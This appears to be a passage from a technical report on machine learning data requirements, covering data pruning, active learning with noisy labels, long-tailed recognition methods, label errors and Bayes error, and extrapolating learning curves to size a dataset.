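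In experiments on three image collections, Sorscher and colleagues got error to fall faster than a power law over the range they tested. On ImageNet, however, they could discard only about 20% of the examples without losing accuracy. Every ranking method they tried also worsened the imbalance between classes, which lowered performance until they moved the classes back towards balance. A team that discarded examples without this correction could lose the rare ones it most needed.

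Later work narrows the claim. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score examples and keep the top ones generally do badly when they keep 30% or less of the data, and so can't beat the power law. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives conditions under which a pruned dataset beats the full one, such as limited computing power or unreliable labels, and confirms its predictions on ImageNet.

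In *Are All Data Necessary?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested pruning on driving data. They divided the space around the car into a grid and favored recordings whose paths made the dataset cover the grid more evenly. Removing 40% of a million examples left the driving score almost unchanged, at 84.5 against 84.2, but removing 50% lowered it to 79.1. They used a model shrunk from 4.1 million parameters to 300,000, and a larger one might have benefited from the discarded data.

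### How label noise limits active learning

In theory, choosing examples can change the shape of the learning curve. Suppose a car should brake for any object taller than some unknown height between 0 and 1 metre, and people always label examples correctly. With random examples, finding the height to within a millimetre takes on the order of 1,000 labels. A learner that can choose its examples asks about half a metre first, then about the middle of whichever half remains, and needs about ten. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) states that random examples for such a problem require at least on the order of 1/ε labels, where ε is the target error. Repeated halving needs only about log(1/ε). Each additional label then halves the error, so the error falls exponentially with the number of labels.

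Wrong or ambiguous labels remove this advantage once the target is strict enough. Let ν be the noise rate, the error of the best rule the learner could choose, and let ε now be the error above that level. *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (Kääriäinen, 2006) showed that a learner can need on the order of ν²/ε² labels even if it chooses its examples as well as possible.

A simple case shows where the formula comes from:

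1. Suppose that all the noise lies in one kind of scene, which makes up about a share ν of driving, and that labellers split almost evenly on whether the car should brake there.
2. One answer is slightly more common. Choosing the wrong one adds an error of ε, so the labels favour the right answer by only about ε/ν.
3. Detecting that small a bias is like detecting a slightly unfair coin. It takes about 1/(ε/ν)² labels, which is ν²/ε².
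4. A learner that labels at random reaches this kind of scene only a share ν of the time, so it needs about 1/ν times as many labels, or ν/ε².

If ν is 5% and ε is 1%, the formulas give about 25 chosen labels or 500 random ones, ignoring constant factors. If ε is 0.1%, they give 2,500 and 50,000. Choosing examples cuts the number of labels twentyfold in both cases, but each halving of ε needs four times as many labels under either method. Since ν counts every error the best available rule makes, a model too simple for the task can raise ν, as careless labelling can.

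For years, theorists could prove savings of this kind only in restricted cases. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) found that active learning reduced the number of labels by a factor of roughly 1/ν for one well-behaved type of noise, but left open whether this held in general. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proved that with noisy labels, active learning needs fewer labels for every set of rules a learner might choose from. It multiplies the main term of the label count by a factor proportional to ν, which does not change as ε shrinks.

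## Rare classes in image recognition

A search can only find rare examples that were already recorded. Once it has found them all, engineers can still change how a model learns from those few. Image recognition researchers have tried many ways of doing this on public datasets in which a few classes have many pictures and most have few. Their results help distinguish errors on rare cases caused by too little data from those caused by using the data poorly.

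### Datasets with a long tail

*Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet with 115,800 images in 1,000 classes. The largest class has 1,280 images and the smallest has 5. The paper also introduced Places-LT, which was made in a similar way and has 365 kinds of scene.

iNaturalist 2018 is uneven by nature, because people photograph some species much more often than others. *Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels* (2023) gives its size as 437,500 training images of 8,142 species, with 2 to 1,000 images per species. *LVIS* (2019) introduced a dataset for a harder task, in which a model has to outline each object in a photograph as well as name it. The plan was for 164,000 images and about 2 million objects. A half-finished release had 1,230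 categories, and roughly 75% of them appeared in 100 training images or fewer.

In ImageNet-LT and similar datasets, researchers usually call a class common if it has more than 100 training images and rare if it has fewer than 20. Every class has the same number of test images (50 in ImageNet-LT), so a class with 5 training images counts as much towards the overall score as one with 1,280.

### Whether common classes help rare ones

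Companies collect common cases all the time, so it would help if training on them also improved a model's recognition of rare ones. Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, tested this on photographs from eBird, a site where birdwatchers record sightings. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet.

When trained on 10 pictures of each of 1,000 species, the network named 33.2% of the test pictures correctly. With 100 pictures of each, it named 71.5% correctly. Across the evenly balanced datasets, ten times as many pictures at least halved the error rate, which implies a learning-curve exponent of at least 0.3.

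They then gave 10 of the species 10,000 pictures each and left the other 990 with 10 each. Accuracy on the 10 favoured species rose from 24.7% to 94.7%, but on the other 990 it rose only from 33.2% to 34.8%. The training set grew from 10,000 pictures to about 110,000, but overall accuracy rose by only about two points, whereas spreading the same number of pictures evenly across all the species would have more than doubled it.

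Van Horn and Perona concluded that almost nothing transfers from common classes to rare ones, but another of their measurements complicates this. They increased the number of training pictures for 100 common species while keeping 900 rare species at 10 each. They then tested the network on the rare species, first letting it choose among all 1,000 species and then among only the 900 rare ones.

| Pictures of each common species | Accuracy on rare species, all answers allowed | Accuracy on rare species, only rare answers allowed |
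|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| 100 | 34.5% | 40.5% |
| 1,000 | 38.6% | 50.9% |

The right-hand column shows that pictures of common birds taught the network to tell rare birds apart. The network lost most of this benefit in the full test because it labelled many rare birds as common ones. Better use of the same pictures could therefore recover up to 12 points. With 100 pictures of each rare species instead of 10, the figure in the bottom right corner rose to 75.3%, so the lack of pictures still accounted for about twice as many lost points as the mislabelling.

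Collecting those extra pictures would be slow. Van Horn and Perona say that a few thousand birdwatchers took about a year to collect the eBird dataset. They estimate that getting 10,000 pictures of each of the top 2,000 species would take 100 years.

### Showing rare classes more often

Resampling changes how often each class appears in training. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, describe the options with one formula:

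p_j = n_j^q / (n_1^q + n_2^q + ... + n_C^q)

Here p_j is the chance that the next training picture comes from class j, n_j is the number of pictures in that class, and C is the number of classes. Ordinary training has q = 1, and q = 0 gives every class the same chance. Progressive sampling starts with ordinary training and shifts gradually towards equal chances.

With class-balanced sampling (q = 0) on ImageNet-LT, each picture in a five-image class appears 256 times as often as each picture in a 1,280-image class. The network trains on the same five pictures repeatedly and may memorise them without learning what else the class can look like. It also trains on less of the variety in the common classes.

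Resampling doesn't always improve accuracy, even on rare classes. In one of Van Horn and Perona's tests, accuracy on rare species was 33.5% when every species was equally likely to be sampled and 38.6% with ordinary sampling.

### Weighting by the effective number of examples

Engineers can give mistakes on rare classes more weight in training instead of repeating pictures. The obvious weight is 1/n, where n is the number of pictures in the class, but this often works badly when class sizes differ greatly. In *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019) argue that n overstates how much information a common class provides, because many of its pictures are near-duplicates. They replace n with an estimate of how many pictures add something new.

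1. Suppose a class contains N different kinds of picture, and E_(n−1) is the expected number of kinds covered by the first n − 1 pictures.
2. The next picture repeats a kind already covered with probability E_(n−1)/N, and otherwise adds one.
3. The expected number after n pictures is therefore E_n = 1 + β·E_(n−1), where β = (N−1)/N.
4. Starting from E_1 = 1, this gives the effective number:

E_n = (1 − β^n) / (1 − β)

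The formula has almost the same shape as the curves that Dimlioglu and colleagues fitted to clusters of driving clips, which level off as more clips from a cluster add less new information. Cui and colleagues weight each example by 1/E_n for its class. If N is 1,000, then 1,280 pictures count as about 722 and five pictures count as about five. Each rare-class picture then gets about 145 times the weight of a common-class one, instead of the 256 times it would get if the weights were based on raw counts. If N is 100, it gets only about 20 times the weight.

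On iNaturalist 2018, this weighting cut the error of a 50-layer network from 42.9% to 38.9%, about the same as that of a 152-layer network without it. The improvement may not come from the class weights alone, because Cui and colleagues also used a focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model classifies poorly.

N is unknown, so they used a single value for all classes and chose it by trial. The choice can greatly affect the error. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. On a version whose largest class had 200 times as many pictures as its smallest, ordinary training gave an error of 65.2%. Weighting the same loss with β = 0.9999, which is close to weighting by 1/n, raised the error to 74.5%.

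Training for longer can work as well as reweighting. Kang and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on iNaturalist 2018 without reweighting for 200 passes through the data and reached 65.8% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for Cui and colleagues' weighted version.

### Correcting only the last layer

Most layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer uses a set of weights for each class to turn the features into a score for that class. In Kang and colleagues' networks, common classes ended up with larger weights than rare ones, which made the networks more likely to assign borderline pictures to common classes.

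They first trained the whole network on the natural mix of classes. They then froze the features and either retrained the last layer with every class sampled equally often or divided each class's weights in that layer by a power of their overall size. Retraining only the last layer gave 49.5% accuracy on ImageNet-LT, while retraining the whole network with equal sampling gave 46.3%. As in Van Horn and Perona's restricted test, ordinary training had produced good features, and the main fault was in the final choice between classes.

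Dividing by the size of the weights works only if common classes have the larger ones. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, showed that this holds for networks trained with SGD and momentum, but not for networks trained with Adam. They instead adjust the scores directly, which is known as logit adjustment. The model picks the class y with the highest value of

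f_y(x) − τ·log(π_y)

where f_y(x) is the model's score for class y on picture x, π_y is that class's share of the training data, and τ sets the strength of the correction. With τ = 1, this is the same as dividing the model's probability for each class by the class's share. Suppose the model gives 95% to a class with 1,280 training pictures and 1% to a class with five. After the division, the rare class wins by a factor of about 2.7.

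Menon and colleagues show that this correction is the best possible rule when every class counts equally and the model's probabilities are accurate, but the probabilities are often inaccurate for rare classes. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that it also assumes a class's training pictures look like its test pictures, and a handful of pictures can't represent a whole class.

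### What each remedy gained and cost

The table shows Kang and colleagues' accuracy figures for 50-layer networks. The gap is the difference between common and rare classes, in percentage points.

| Dataset and method | Common | Middling | Rare | Gap | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet-LT** | | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 58.2 | 44.4 |
| Equal chances for every class | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 46.3 | 45.1 |
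| Progressive sampling | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 42.5 | 47.2 |
| Last layer retrained | 61.8 | 46.2 | 27.4 | 34.4 | 49.6 |
| Last layer's weights rescaled | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 28.4 | 49.4 |
| **iNaturalist 2018** | | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 75.7 | 66.9 | 61.7 | 14.0 | 65.8 |
| Last layer retrained | 73.2 | 68.8 | 66.1 | 7.1 | 68.2 |
| Last layer's weights rescaled | 71.1 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 1.8 | 69.3 |

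Rescaling the last layer, which required no new images, halved the gap between common and rare classes on ImageNet-LT and nearly closed it on iNaturalist, but lowered scores on common classes by five to seven points. Rescaling works only once, and rare ImageNet-LT classes still scored about half as well as common ones. A larger network raised scores for common, medium and rare classes. With 152 layers and rescaled weights, the scores were 62.2, 50.1 and 35.8, respectively.

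Combining remedies for rare classes can overcorrect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested resampling and logit adjustment on a long-tailed CIFAR-100, together with the paper's own method of altering training images. With resampling, the model scored 64.3% on common classes and 18.2% on rare ones. Adding logit adjustment raised accuracy on rare classes to 31.4% but lowered it on common ones to 48.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 45.8% to 45.0%.

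These overall scores come from balanced test sets, but a deployed system meets common cases more often. In *SciLT*, Chen and Su (2026) tested models on chest X-rays (NIH-Chest) and pictures of skin disease (ISIC), keeping the classes at their natural frequencies. Overall accuracy is the share of all pictures that the model got right, and the class average counts every class equally.

| Training method | NIH-Chest, overall | NIH-Chest, class average | ISIC, overall | ISIC, class average |
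|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.0 | 13.6 | 75.3 | 58.1 |
| Class-balanced loss | 30.9 | 17.3 | 58.9 | 55.1 |
| Logit adjustment | 22.2 | 24.6 | 66.5 | 65.9 |
| Pretrained model | 39.7 | 11.1 | 79.9 | 62.2 |
| Pretrained model, logit adjustment | 19.7 | 20.8 | 71.1 | 72.4 |

Logit adjustment improved the class average on both datasets, but on chest X-rays it raised the share of wrong answers from 59% to 78%. It could still be the right choice there if missing a rare disease does far more harm than a mistake about a common one, but someone has to decide how much more. On ISIC, class-balanced loss lowered both measures.

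### What pretrained models changed

The largest gains on these benchmarks came from outside data. A foundation model is trained on a very large general dataset, and engineers then fine-tune it on a smaller one for their own task. Chen and Su compared four earlier methods with several fine-tuned foundation models.

| Dataset | Best earlier method | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 60.9 | 77.2 |
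| Places-LT | 41.2 | 51.5 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 76.1 | 80.2 |

On ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, accuracy has improved more on rare classes than on common ones. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) reports 53.8% on the rare classes of Places-LT, higher than any overall score for that dataset in Chen and Su's comparison. Kang and colleagues had earlier reached 8.2% on those classes with ordinary training and 31.8% with rescaled weights. On Places-LT, the gap between common and rare classes has almost disappeared.

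Researchers still test new methods on ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist 2018, as *VICAL* (2026) does, but a class that is rare in a benchmark may no longer be rare in a model's training data. Liu and colleagues made most of their rare classes by deleting pictures of ordinary objects and scenes, and a foundation model has probably seen many pictures of the same things elsewhere. The improvement on iNaturalist, which has thousands of similar species, was much smaller, and accuracy on common species fell slightly.

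Chen and Su's chest X-rays are even less like everyday photographs. Their model, pretrained on images paired with text, did worse on them than a small network trained from scratch. After ordinary fine-tuning, the pretrained model correctly classified 31.9% of images in the common classes, 1.3% in the moderately common ones and none in the rare ones. Pretraining did help on the skin images, so it can be useful even for images unlike everyday photographs.

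### Concepts that are rare in the pretraining data

If foundation models do well on a class because it was in their pretraining data, their accuracy should depend on how often it appeared there. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) grouped concepts by their frequency in the pretraining data and measured how well models recognised them without further training. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of frequency, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the data by about the same factor. Accuracy was significantly lower on average for concepts that never appeared. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) also links a model's accuracy on a concept to the concept's frequency in pretraining.

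If accuracy on a concept rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in its frequency, raising accuracy from 40% to 70% would take 1,000 times as many examples of it. A developer who collected them by enlarging the whole dataset at random would need a dataset 1,000 times as large.

A line fitted across many concepts doesn't prove that adding examples of one concept would move that concept along the line. Concepts that people rarely photograph may also be harder to recognise or to describe in a caption. Van Horn and Perona's experiment is stronger evidence on this point because they varied the number of pictures of the same species.

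The accuracy gap between common and rare classes has closed on some benchmarks, mainly because the benchmarks' rare classes are not rare in the models' pretraining data. The gap remains for concepts that are scarce in that data and for specialised images that differ greatly from it.

### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

Some remaining errors don't belong to any rare class. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related prompts.

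The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions. With four tries, they succeeded at least once on every family. A model that gets 97% of single tries right and makes its errors at random would get four in a row right about 89% of the time. A small rate of scattered errors would therefore produce a score close to 85.8%, even if there were no type of question that the models always failed.

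Scattered errors are hard to repair by collecting data because they don't point to a missing kind of example. Kelly and colleagues did find that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped the models much less than it did on text. That suggests a general weakness in reading images, which is a much broader target than a rare class.

### What class benchmarks leave out

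In ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist, every rare class is already named and its pictures labelled, but a company repairing a deployed system usually has to discover the class first. Liu and colleagues' original test partly covered this problem by including pictures from classes absent from training, which the model had to flag as unfamiliar. Even their best method had a detection error of 18%. Kang and colleagues scored only the known classes, so their figures measure how well a model separates rare classes that engineers have already identified.

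The benchmarks also define rarity by how often a label appears. Jiang and colleagues' detector did far worse on long vehicles than on ordinary ones, although both had the same label. A motorcyclist lying in the road may likewise be labeled as a person, one of the most common classes in driving datasets.

ImageNet-LT has 50 test pictures for a class with five training pictures. A company with 55 pictures of a rare failure would want to train on most of them, since Van Horn and Perona's results suggest that the extra examples would help far more than any rebalancing. That might leave only five for testing. If the repaired model got four of those five right, its true accuracy on that failure could be from about 28% to 99%.

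## Label errors, ambiguity and the floor under the error rate

A test score of four right out of five means even less if one of the five labels is wrong. Labels are often wrong, and some inputs are too unclear for anyone to label reliably. Either problem can flatten a learning curve, but a flat curve doesn't always mean the model has stopped improving. The table separates four easily confused causes.

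| Cause | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random label errors in training | Annotators occasionally click the wrong button | The model needs more data |
| Systematic label errors in training | Annotators routinely skip distant pedestrians | The model learns to skip them too, and more data with the same labels doesn't help |
| Ambiguous inputs | An image is too dark to show whether a shape is a person | No model that sees only this image can do better |
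| Label errors in the test set | The test label for a cyclist says "pedestrian" | The measured error has a floor, but the true error may not |

### Random errors raise the price of data

Suppose the labels answer a yes-or-no question, and annotators get a fraction η of them wrong at random. If η is 20%, every 100 labels for the same kind of scene contain about 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The right answer leads by 60 instead of 100. In general, errors shrink the lead by a factor of 1 − 2η. The number of labels it takes to detect a lead grows as one over the square of the lead, so the model needs about

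1/(1 − 2η)²

times as much data. That is 1.6 times as much when 10% of labels are wrong, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. At 50%, the labels carry no information.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the proof, which goes back to Angluin and Laird in 1988. Suppose a learner chooses from H candidate rules the one that disagrees least with its training labels. Its true error will be below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples n satisfies

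n ≥ 2·ln(2H/δ) / (ε²·(1 − 2η)²)

Random errors don't set a floor, because the target ε can be as small as the team likes. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that the factor of 1/(1 − 2η)² is unavoidable, even for a learner that receives its examples as quantum states. For K classes instead of two, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that some deep networks still approach the lowest possible error if annotators mislabel fewer than (K−1)/K of the examples at random, which is 90% for ten classes.

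In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. At that extreme, about 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with 10 from random labelling alone. The best network still classified 91% of the test digits correctly.

To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. Counting the random labels, the training set grew from 22,000 examples to 510,000, a factor of about 23. This roughly matches the theory, which predicts growth by the square of the ratio between the correct label's leads over each wrong one. That lead fell from 1/11 to 1/51, which gives a predicted factor of about 21.

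Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others. The network remained accurate until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one, and then its accuracy collapsed.

### Systematic errors teach the wrong answer

A model learns the most common label for each kind of input. If annotators mislabel one kind of scene more than half the time, the model will learn the mistake, and more data will reinforce it.

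In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) found errors of this sort in KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes. They relabelled its 7,481 training images, with at least 11 people voting on the class of each object. Experts who checked a sample found that the original labels missed 41.5% of the visible objects and the new labels missed 11.6%. The first figure includes objects in areas that the original annotators had deliberately marked as not worth labelling, and most of the missing objects were small or unclear. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only clear objects at least 40 pixels tall, the new labels added just 2.4%.

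One detector trained on the original KITTI labels scored 78.5 out of 100 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Some of that drop is expected because the added objects are hard to see. But a general-purpose detector that had not been trained specifically on KITTI improved from 29.2 to 39.4. The KITTI-trained detector had probably learned to ignore the objects that annotators had left unlabeled.

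Models can also learn arbitrary labelling habits. ImageNet gives each picture one label even if it shows several objects. Pictures in the "desktop computer" class usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are classes too. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) calculated that, for this class, a model choosing at random among the valid labels would match the official one about 30% of the time. One leading model matched it 71% of the time.

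Beyer and colleagues also discarded the roughly 10% of training images whose labels disagreed with a strong model's predictions, then trained a 50-layer network on the rest. Compared with training on all the images, this raised accuracy on carefully rechecked labels from 81.6% to 83.3% with long training, but by only 0.3 points with short training. A filter like this is risky for rare cases, though, because a strong model may also disagree with a correct label on an unusual image.

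### Labels made by software

Companies with large fleets label much of their data automatically, so the pattern of the software's mistakes matters as much as their number. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) describes four detectors that use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They were trained on 941 frames that software had labelled. Measured against human labels, all four were more accurate than the software's labels, as one would expect if many of the software's errors were random and cancelled out. In *MonoSOWA* (2025), a car detector trained on software's labels and then on a quarter of the human labels beat one trained from scratch on all of the human labels.

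Labelling software also makes systematic errors. *IndoorCrowd* (2026), a study of indoor scenes, compared three labelling tools with human annotators. The tools' average precision was 0.90 to 0.96 in most scenes but fell to between 0.43 and 0.78 in the most crowded one, where people were small and often hid each other. If the same holds on roads, a company would do best to concentrate its human labelling on crowded scenes. Human labels are an imperfect reference too, because annotators have to guess the full extent of a vehicle from a few laser readings. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) therefore also checked its automatic labels against a vehicle whose size and position the researchers knew.

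### Ambiguous inputs and the Bayes error

The lowest error rate that any model could reach with a given kind of input is called the Bayes error. For a yes-or-no question, it is

E[min(p(x), 1 − p(x))]

Here p(x) is the probability that the answer for input x is "yes", and E is the average over all inputs. If 70% of the dark shapes that look a certain way are people, the best a model can do is always say "person" and be wrong on 30% of them.

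The Bayes error depends on the model's inputs. For example, a lidar reading might resolve an ambiguity in a dark image. Baniodeh and colleagues suspected that the constant in Waymo's curve came partly from the limited information given to the models. Using later video frames to label earlier ones, as Tesla did, doesn't remove this kind of floor, because the model on the road doesn't have the later frames when it makes a prediction.

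One way to estimate the Bayes error is to have many people label each input and average the share who gave the less popular answer. If ten people split 10–0, 9–1 and 6–4 on three images, the estimate is 17%. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proved in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that this estimate tends to be slightly too low. In one example with about 50 labels per image, they calculated that the bias was at most 0.28 percentage points.

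The larger risk is that the labellers see something different from what the original annotators saw. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, the Bayes error estimated from repeated labels was higher than an existing model's 0.05% error. The estimate must have been too high, because no model can beat the true Bayes error. Ushio and colleagues explain that the people who supplied the repeated labels saw only the shrunken pictures, while the official labels reflect the full-size originals. They propose a correction that works if the labellers' uncertainty at least ranks the pictures in the right order. Other estimators don't use repeated labels, and *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) compares several of them on synthetic data.

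### Wrong answers in the test set

Wrong test labels distort the measurement without changing the model. A model disagrees with a label either when the model is wrong and the label is right, or when the model is right and the label is wrong. For a yes-or-no question with a fraction η of test labels flipped at random, Diochnos gives

measured error = η + (1 − 2η) · true error

If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model has a measured error of 5%. Halving the true error from 2% to 1% lowers the measured error only from 6.8% to 5.9%. The measured error will therefore level off near 5% even if the true error keeps falling as a power law.

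In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. Software flagged examples whose labels looked doubtful given a trained model's predictions. Five paid workers then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest sets, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for handwritten digits, 5.8% for ImageNet and 10% for a collection of sketches, with the digits lowest and the sketches highest of the ten.

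These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the examples that the software didn't flag. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation images. The paper concluded that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet class. Another third of the images had more than one valid label.

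Errors on this scale can obscure the differences between good models. Measured against Beyer and colleagues' rechecked labels, ImageNet's original labels were 90.0% accurate and the two best single models were about 90.5% accurate.

Some of the remaining errors are real. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examines all 676 apparent mistakes that one model made on a 20,000-image subset of ImageNet. The model scored 96.3% against labels that already allowed several answers per image. Five reviewers judged 298 of the mistakes (44%) to be acceptable answers, unclear cases or label errors. The other 378 were real mistakes, and about 41% of those were obvious, such as calling dough a jigsaw puzzle.

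Label errors can also hide a fault that engineers could repair. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned 15 older benchmarks on which language models already scored well. They inspected every question that at least one of several models got wrong, then corrected wrong labels and removed badly written questions. In a set of simple arithmetic problems, average errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3. In a test of what pronouns refer to, they fell only from 16.6 to 15.0, so almost all of those errors were the models' own mistakes.

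With the noise removed, Vendrow and colleagues could see patterns in the remaining errors. One model calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. On similar problems where the answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. Developers would have missed this pattern if they had blamed the last few errors on bad questions.

### Why wrong labels do most harm in the tail

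Random label errors average out only when there are enough examples. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, a class with 1,000 examples will almost never have more wrong labels than right ones, but in a class with ten examples, at least half of the labels will be wrong about 3% of the time. When that happens, random errors do the same damage as systematic ones.

Mislabeled common cases can also make up much of a rare class. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pictures of people standing and ten of people lying in the road. If annotators mark one standing person in 1,000 as lying down, half of the pictures labeled as lying down will be wrong. Diochnos gives a worst-case version, proved by Kearns and Li. Suppose one kind of scene makes up 1% of the correctly labeled data, and every bad example shows that scene with the wrong label. Once bad examples make up just under 1% of the whole dataset,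 right and wrong labels are equally common for that scene, and no learner can tell which is right, however much data it gets.

Searching for failures makes this worse, because a wrong label looks like a failure of the model. Suppose a company has a million labelled recordings, 0.5% of them wrongly labelled, and a model that gets one in 1,000 wrong. If the company collects every recording where the model and the label disagree, it gets about 1,000 real failures and 5,000 labelling mistakes. As the model improves, a smaller share of these disagreements are real failures. When it gets only one in 10,000 wrong, the same 5,000 labelling mistakes make up about 98% of the collection.

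Boosting is especially vulnerable to label errors. If it doubles an example's weight each time the model disagrees with the label, a mislabelled example will count 1,024 times as much after ten rounds of disagreement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe boosting as having "zero tolerance for noise" and consider it unusable with automatic labels. Mobileye's tool Meteor filters out isolated labelling mistakes by testing variations of a scene, but it may not catch systematic ones. If annotators routinely skip people whose legs are hidden, a model that detects those people will seem to fail in every variation, and training on the collected scenes would teach it to stop detecting them.

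Software can find only some label errors, and people still have to check what it flags. Penquitt and colleagues tested ways of finding label errors in the KITTI driving dataset. Flagging objects on which a detector had a high loss found 25% of the errors, and only 21% of the flagged objects were errors. Flagging objects that a detector confidently found but the labels lacked found 62% of the errors, and 57% of the flags were correct.

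### Telling a floor from slow progress

A learning curve can need a great deal of data to show a floor in the error rate, but relabelling a few hundred examples can show where a floor might come from. The easiest check is to review a sample of the model's apparent mistakes. When Vasudevan and colleagues did this, the measured error fell from 3.7% to 2.1% with no new training.

The review should include some apparent successes too, because a model can match a wrong label. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced ImageNet's wrong labels more often than smaller ones. Reviewers should also not see a suggested answer. Penquitt and colleagues found that people shown a proposed class for kitchen objects chose it about 17 percentage points more often than people who saw no suggestion.

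The rate at which people disagree gives a rough range for the floor. Suppose two people independently answer the same yes-or-no question about each image and differ on 6% of images. If both answers reflect real uncertainty about the image, the Bayes error is between half the disagreement rate and the full rate, or 3% to 6%. The lower limit follows from a 1967 result by Cover and Hart, which *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) describes. A model with 12% error would still have plenty of room to improve. Carelessness also causes disagreement, so it helps to let the labellers discuss the images they disagree on. Vasudevan and colleagues' reviewers often changed their verdicts when one of them pointed out a detail that the others had missed.

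If people still disagree after a discussion, the engineers can give them more information, such as a sharper image, a lidar scan or the seconds of video before and after. If they then agree, the original input lacked information the model needs. Volkov and colleagues had a photograph of a snake that could have been either of two nearly identical species, and they identified it by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The label is now reliable, but a model that sees only the photograph still lacks the information to tell the species apart. Engineers can add a sensor to a car, but they can't give the car video of the next few seconds. When only later events resolve the doubt, more training data won't help, and the car has to drive cautiously enough to be safe under either answer.

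## Estimating the data a target error rate needs

A team that has checked its labels and still wants a lower error rate has to decide how much data to order. Ordering too much is expensive. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) calculated in *How Much More Data Do I Need?* that outlining the cars in 100,000 driving images takes between 170 and 460 days of nonstop work, assuming ten cars per image and 15 to 40 seconds per car. If the team orders too little, it has to send drivers out again and wait for another round of labelling.

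### Extending a pilot curve

The usual way to estimate the amount is old. *Seer*, a thesis on predicting how fast classifiers learn, traces it back at least 75 years. It has four steps:

1. Draw subsets of increasing size from the existing data, each containing the one before.
2. Train the same model on each subset and measure its error on the same test set.
3. Fit a formula to the results, usually the plateau curve, error(n) = E + B·n^(−α).
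4. Solve the formula for the number of examples at which the error equals the target:

n = (B / (target − E))^(1/α)

Suppose the error is 10% with 10,000 examples and 7% with 40,000, and the target is 2%. Two results aren't enough to determine three unknowns, so the team has to assume a floor. With no floor, α is log(10/7)/log(4), or about 0.26, and cutting the error fivefold, from 10% to 2%, takes about 520 times the original 10,000 examples. With a floor of 1%, α is about 0.29, and the part of the error above the floor has to shrink ninefold, from 9 points to 1. With a floor of 2%, the error never reaches the target.

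| Assumed floor | Error at 20,000 | Error at 160,000 | Error at 640,000 | Examples needed for 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.37% | 4.90% | 3.43% | 5.2 million |
| 1% | 8.35% | 5.00% | 3.67% | 18 million |
| 2% | 8.32% | 5.13% | 3.95% | never |

All three curves fit both pilot results exactly. A third run with 20,000 training examples would barely help, because the predictions there differ by about 0.04 percentage points, and detecting that gap would take well over a million test examples. With 10,000 test examples, the team would have to train on roughly 640,000 examples, 16 times the pilot, to tell the top curve from the bottom one with any confidence. The middle curve would still be hard to distinguish from either.

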